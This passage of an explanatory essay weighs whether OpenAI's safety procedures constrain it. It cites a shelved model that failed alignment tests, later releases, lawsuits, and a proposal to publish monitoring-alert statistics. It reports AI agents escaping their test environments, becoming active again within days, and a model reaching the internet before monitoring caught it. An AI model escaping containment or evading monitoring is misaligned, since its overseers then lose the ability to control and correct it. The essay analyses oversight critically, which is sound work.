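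In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is stronger evidence than the August pause that safety procedures constrain OpenAI, because the company shelved a launch over a poor test result. It had presented the August pause as time to improve security, not as something a rule required. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would have more reason to trust that decision if they could see that the new model had passed the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

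Sceptics can point to repeated failures. OpenAI's security team dealt with one outbreak in early July, but the agents were active again within days. Another model reached the internet in September, after OpenAI had announced its reforms, although this time monitoring caught it quickly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Axios also observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some of their work, but that "neither is stopping."

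The two readings are partly about different procedures. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is evidence about its release rules. Nearly all the known failures happened during training or internal testing, before those rules applied, and release rules offer little protection against damage a model does at that stage. Someone could reasonably trust OpenAI more than before to hold back a product that fails its tests and still doubt that it can contain its unreleased models.

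Outside pressure also makes it harder to tell why a company shows restraint. Khaleej Times reports that the White House responded to Anthropic's incidents by requiring AI companies to report and fix security problems, and a safety group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the break-in, in addition to California's lawsuit. A company that pauses training under this pressure may be following its own rules or avoiding punishment. As long as the pressure lasts, the motive may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the company will stop the next dangerous test in time.

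OpenAI's 30-minute rule could provide clearer evidence than another announced pause. The company could publish how many serious alerts it received each quarter and how often staff either paused the activity or showed that the alert was false in time. If staff met the deadline for 39 of 40 alerts, outsiders would know that they usually followed the rule and could ask what happened the other time. Someone would still need to look for dangerous behavior that never triggered an alert.
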